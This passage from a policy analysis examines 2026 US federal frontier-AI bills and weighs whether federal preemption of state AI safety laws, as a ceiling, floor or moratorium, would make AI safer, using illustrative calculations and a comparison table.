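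The FRONTIER Act provided less support for the officials who would run its system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill created its main regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in one line of the definitions. The bill also did not include the June draft's $100 million a year for CAISI.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The July text won over some critics of the June draft. On Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the new text's narrower preemption and strong audit rules. Others still objected to any federal limit on state safety laws. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups asked for binding federal standards and a "strong floor" that states could exceed.

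Trahan's November 19 revision adopted that approach. It would allow New York to shorten its 72-hour reporting deadline to 48 hours, which the July text would have prohibited.

The same day, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs, a California Democrat, wrote the outline with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. By early December they had turned it into a discussion draft.

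Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get federal approval before releasing advanced models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three.

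### The position in December 2026

None of these bills has become law. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will then control both chambers. They will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require in the Senate, and President Trump can veto what they pass.

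The administration has become more willing to regulate frontier AI. In June it set up voluntary testing of models before release, and a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's licensing plan would effectively write the administration's current approach into law.

Agreement on federal safety rules therefore looks more likely than it did in 2025, but agreement on state power may be harder. Obernolte promoted the July bill as a way to prevent differing state rules, and a floor would still allow many of them. Trahan's revision may need the support of Republicans who backed the original to prevent those differences, so preemption could return as part of a deal.

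## Would federal preemption make AI safer?

Federal preemption could make AI safer if the federal rules prevented more harm than the state rules they displaced. Many people who defend state AI laws want federal ones too, but they disagree with supporters of preemption about whether Congress should override the state laws at the same time.

Bullock accepts much of both cases. In July 2026, Bullock called the June draft of the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought passing it as written would do more harm than good.

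### The argument that preemption would make AI safer

The safety case for preemption has five premises:

1. Developers train one model for the whole country, so AI development is a single national market.
2. A catastrophe involving a model would not stop at a state border.
3. Only the federal government has the classified information, expert staff and rulemaking power to supervise frontier developers.
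4. Overlapping state rules take safety staff away from safety work.
5. A federal rule would be at least as strict as the state rules it displaced, and officials would enforce it.

If all five are true, one federal rule would protect people better than several state ones.

The premise of a single market rests on Frazier's point that developers cannot afford a separate training run for each state. In its recommendations to Congress, the White House similarly called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

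Supporters of preemption are right about training, but a national market spreads protection as well as costs. If Illinois's audit led a developer to fix a dangerous weakness, people in Ohio would get the safer model too. Selling one model everywhere increases the effects of both good and bad state rules.

Frazier's main example of a danger that crosses borders is biological weapons, which AI has made easier to create. He cites researchers from Georgia Tech and Yale who concluded that technical measures for detecting and limiting such attacks rest on unfounded assumptions. He argues that only a national effort can prepare the country.

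Suppose a safety rule would prevent $10 billion in expected harm, spread evenly across the country, but would cost the state that adopted it $500 million in lost business. A state with 4% of the population would avoid only $400 million in harm, so it would reject the rule even though the country would gain far more than it lost. A federal minimum would solve that problem, but preventing a state from adopting the rule when it was willing to accept the loss would not.

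Frazier would answer that the harms of regulation cross borders too, because a state rule that delays a model delays its medical uses elsewhere. Such a delay could lead to deaths, but only if a state law holds up training, and none of the three frontier laws specifies how developers must train their models.

Thierer told Congress that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. An official who does not know which attack methods worry the intelligence agencies will struggle to tell whether a developer's tests cover them.

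Under Illinois's audit law, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, and no state agency is expressly authorized to write detailed rules for audits. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. The main restraint would then be the chance that someone harmed later sues. He doubts that Illinois has the capacity to run such a complex program for companies based in other states, though he does not blame the law's drafting.

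Under the June draft, the federal agency that licensed auditors would also have set minimum standards for their work and rules on conflicts of interest. Developers would still have hired their own auditors, but an auditor that approved everything could have lost its license.

Bullock's other example is xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a short, general framework for its safety practices. California has no realistic way to demand more. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards for these documents. New York's regulator also has some power to write rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial agency could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

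States can build expertise if they pay for it. In the mid-2000s California's agencies spent nearly as much on air quality as EPA's air program did, but they had been building up their staff for decades. Bullock thinks AI may need serious regulation within ten years, possibly within two, which would leave most states little time to catch up.

Much of the federal advantage is also still only planned, and the July bill included no funding for its new regulator. Congress could build federal capacity without preempting state laws. Illinois could accept audits by federally licensed auditors as proof of compliance with its own law.

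**Time taken from safety work.** If differing state rules pulled staff away from safety work, state laws could make AI less safe even after Congress had passed a good federal rule. But Thierer's testimony offers no evidence that this happens, and the three frontier laws are similar enough that they have probably diverted little staff time so far.

Better evidence could emerge after January 2027, when New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect. Developers could then record how many hours their safety teams spend on each state's requirements. Figures showing that duplicate filings had delayed tests for dangerous capabilities would greatly strengthen the case for preemption.

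**A strict federal rule that officials enforce.** Past federal rules were sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker than the state rules they replaced. The July bill compared well with the state laws on incident reports and audits, but less well on whistleblower protection.

Enforcement is harder to predict. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock still sees value in a federal law that officials initially neglect, because they could use it if a serious incident changed their minds. Until then, however, a federal ceiling would leave people without a state rule while officials neglected the federal one.

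### Preemption as the price of a federal law

The first three premises support federal regulation, but they do not explain why states should have to stop regulating. The best explanation is that Congress may not pass a strong federal law unless the states lose some power.

Several proposals would pair federal safety requirements with preemption of state laws. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A proposal from Senator Blackburn's office would require large developers to manage catastrophic risks and would preempt state laws on the same subject. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal framework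 will help consumers and industry only if it preempts state law.

Bullock considers it a very reasonable compromise to give up state laws on audits, transparency and incident reporting in exchange for strong federal rules on those same subjects.

Whether the trade is worth making depends partly on what Congress could pass without it. Suppose state laws alone provide 3 points of protection out of 10, a federal ceiling would provide 6, and a federal floor would provide 8. The ceiling has a 50% chance of passing if supporters back it, and the floor has a 20% chance if they insist on it instead. If the bill fails, the state laws remain.

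- Backing the ceiling gives an expected score of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5.
- Insisting on the floor gives 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0.

With these invented numbers, insisting on the floor is better only if its chance of passing is above 30%. Someone who thinks a floor would be safer could therefore reasonably vote for a ceiling.

But preemption also loses votes. *Federalism & Algorithms* reports that bipartisan groups of 260 legislators from all 50 states and 40 state attorneys general opposed the 2025 moratorium. The three leading bills now leave stronger state laws in place, so their sponsors evidently think they can win support without offering preemption, though it isn't yet clear that any of the bills can pass.

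### The argument that preemption would make AI less safe

**States have acted sooner than Congress.** California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws within ten months of one another, while Congress enacted none. The FRONTIER Act has not become law, though it went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Bullock concedes in *AI Federalism* that early rules can commit a government to a poor approach that is hard to abandon. Colorado's 2024 act may have been such a mistake, but the state replaced it before it took effect, so businesses elsewhere never had to follow it. An early mistake by Congress would cover the whole country and could take much longer to fix.

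**Federal preemption can stop states from updating their rules as AI changes.** In November 2025, Bullock wrote that even a three-year ban on state rules may be too long, noting that ChatGPT had not been public three years earlier. He suggests two years for narrow categories of law.

He compares AI with electricity, which first powered American homes in the 1880s. Power plants then had to be within a few miles of their customers, so cities did most of the regulation. States began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress put the federal government in charge of wholesale sales across state lines. Nobody in 1890 could have sensibly divided regulation among cities, states and the federal government. The comparison is imperfect because electricity was a local business at first, while AI companies have served the whole country from the start. The comparison is more persuasive when applied to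 how people use AI, since nobody yet knows what local problems those uses will cause.

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that a federal regulator would keep the rules current. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill would have given the regulator 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and let it revise them later. The regulator could also have raised the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that decide which companies the law covers, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator might have been unable to cover those models, and the bill could have stopped states from doing so.

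Bullock worries more about losing future state laws than existing ones. He expects that as AI becomes more capable and its dangers harder to deny, states will pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026. A federal ceiling would prevent those laws and could lock in the 2026 rules indefinitely.

No one knows how good the state laws that preemption would block would be. States have dropped their strongest proposals since 2024, so preemption might block little more than paperwork. But states' power to respond to new problems is most valuable when legislators cannot foresee them. Bullock himself expected in 2025 that blocking state laws could eventually backfire on industry, because unaddressed harms would build pressure for much harsher regulation.

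A single federal agency could fail because it lacks money, is unwilling to act, or serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. David Rubenstein argues in *Federalism & Algorithms* that dividing power between the states and the federal government makes regulation more resilient, because each level can make up for the other when it does too little and push back when it goes too far.

Under the July bill, only the Secretary of Commerce could have restricted a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. A licensed auditor who found such a danger would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. If the Secretary dismissed the warning, the bill would have given the auditor no other federal office to appeal to.

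Weak state offices could add protection to a stronger federal agency. Suppose the federal agency would miss one serious violation in five, and each of three state offices would miss half. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 2.5% of violations would get past all four (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), compared with 20% for the federal agency alone. The real benefit would be smaller, because all four would rely on documents from the same companies and tend to miss the same violations.

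The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan answered this objection by noting that state attorneys general could have enforced the June draft, giving the country "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". State enforcement would help if federal officials ignored violations, but not if they wrote weak rules. The July bill added some outside scrutiny by requiring Congress's audit office to report annually on whether the licensed auditors were still independent of the AI industry.

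Rubenstein also concedes that states differ in expertise and money, so decentralized regulation can leave people in some states less protected.

**Congress copies state AI laws.** Bullock found that parts of the June draft repeated California's SB 53 almost word for word. DLA Piper traced the draft's main safety provisions to the California, New York and Illinois laws. If states could not pass such laws, Congress would have fewer tested drafts to borrow from. The best reply is that federal drafters could find the same ideas elsewhere.

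### If the moratorium had passed in July 2025

The House version was a flat ban, which courts might have struck down as an order to state legislatures. The Senate tied its version to federal broadband money, so a rich state such as California could have refused the money and kept legislating.

Suppose instead that a flat five-year ban had survived in court. States could not have enforced these laws before July 2030:

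- **Frontier models:** SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.
- **Automated decisions:** Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement, along with California's rules.
- **Chatbots:** the laws in New York, California and Colorado, though Congress might have made an exception for some of the rules that protect children.

The direct loss of safety from preemption would have been modest by December 2026. Of the three frontier laws, only SB 53 had taken effect, and the major developers were publishing safety frameworks before it did. Families could still have sued chatbot companies under general liability law, so the companies might have made many of the same changes. The larger losses would have come later, starting with the loss of New York's reporting rules in 2027 and Illinois's audits in 2028.

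Congress could still have copied from SB 1047, the original RAISE Act that New York's legislature had already passed, and the frameworks that developers had published. A federal bill based on the two state bills might even have been stricter than the June draft. But Congress would not have had the final version of SB 53, which a governor had signed and large developers had accepted.

The moratorium would also have changed the bargaining over a federal bill. Trahan would probably still have started working on one because of Anthropic's Mythos model. But Obernolte would have had less reason to accept audits and fines in exchange for a ban on state laws if one were already in place. Bullock argued that moratoriums in general have this effect, because Congress has less incentive to trade preemption for federal policy once states cannot regulate.

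Suppose Congress had passed a strict federal floor that month, modeled on New York's original act and including its ban on unreasonably risky releases. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, officials could have used a law written for the purpose instead of export controls.

The results might still have been disappointing, because CAISI was small and the department's leadership was skeptical. A rule about releases could also have missed dangers from models that companies used only internally. If the federal rule had set only a minimum standard, California could have filled that gap with SB 53's requirement for regular reports on internal use.

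If the same strict federal rule had been a ceiling instead of a floor, California would have lost its reports on internal use, but little else would have been different by December 2026, because no state had passed a law much stricter than New York's original act. In the first year or two, the content of the federal rule matters far more than whether it is a floor or a ceiling. That choice becomes more important as the technology changes and states find gaps to fill.

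### Four designs compared

The table assumes that both ceilings and the floor start with the same federal duties.

| Design | Duties at the start | Who can tighten them later | Uniformity | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | General laws and companies' own promises | Congress, or states after the ban ends | High, because states have no AI rules to enforce | Only under general laws |
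| Ceiling matched to a federal rule | Stronger or weaker than now, depending on the federal rule | Congress and the federal regulator | High on the subjects the rule covers | Federal officials, and states if Congress lets them |
| Ceiling with an expiry date | Same as a matched ceiling | Same, then states again after it expires | High at first, then uncertain | Same until the federal duties expire |
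| Floor | At least as strong as now | Congress, the federal regulator and any state | Lowest, because states can add duties | Federal officials under federal law, states under their own laws |

On these assumptions, a floor is safest because it keeps every stricter state rule and lets states respond if the federal rule fails. The case for a floor would be weaker if there were clear evidence that differing state rules were taking up safety staff's time, or if two states passed contradictory rules on training, which could force developers to drop a safety measure that one of them required. Insisting on a floor would also be a poor choice if Congress would pass a ceiling but not a floor.

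An expiring ceiling has a safety advantage over a permanent one when AI is changing quickly, because states regain their power without Congress having to act. But DLA Piper points out that the June draft's duties on transparency, incident reporting and audits would also have expired after three years. California could then have gone back to enforcing SB 53, if it had kept the law on its books, but most states would have had no frontier AI law of their own. Short-lived audit duties would also discourage people from starting auditing firms. A permanent ceiling would be safer than the June draft's if Congress was likely to let the federal duties lapse and the regulator kept its rules up to date. Congress could avoid the choice by letting the ceiling expire while keeping the federal duties in force.

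A matched ceiling would be better than leaving the current state laws in place if the regulator had money and staff, issued its standards on time and penalized companies that broke them. The state laws would be preferable if the regulator missed its deadlines or state enforcement ended long before federal duties began. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping state rules in force until the federal ones were ready.

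A moratorium ranks last because it removes duties without adding any. It would do little damage if it lasted only a few months and Congress had already passed a strong federal rule to follow it. It could improve safety if state rules were preventing developers from fixing dangerous models, but the three frontier laws contain no such rule.
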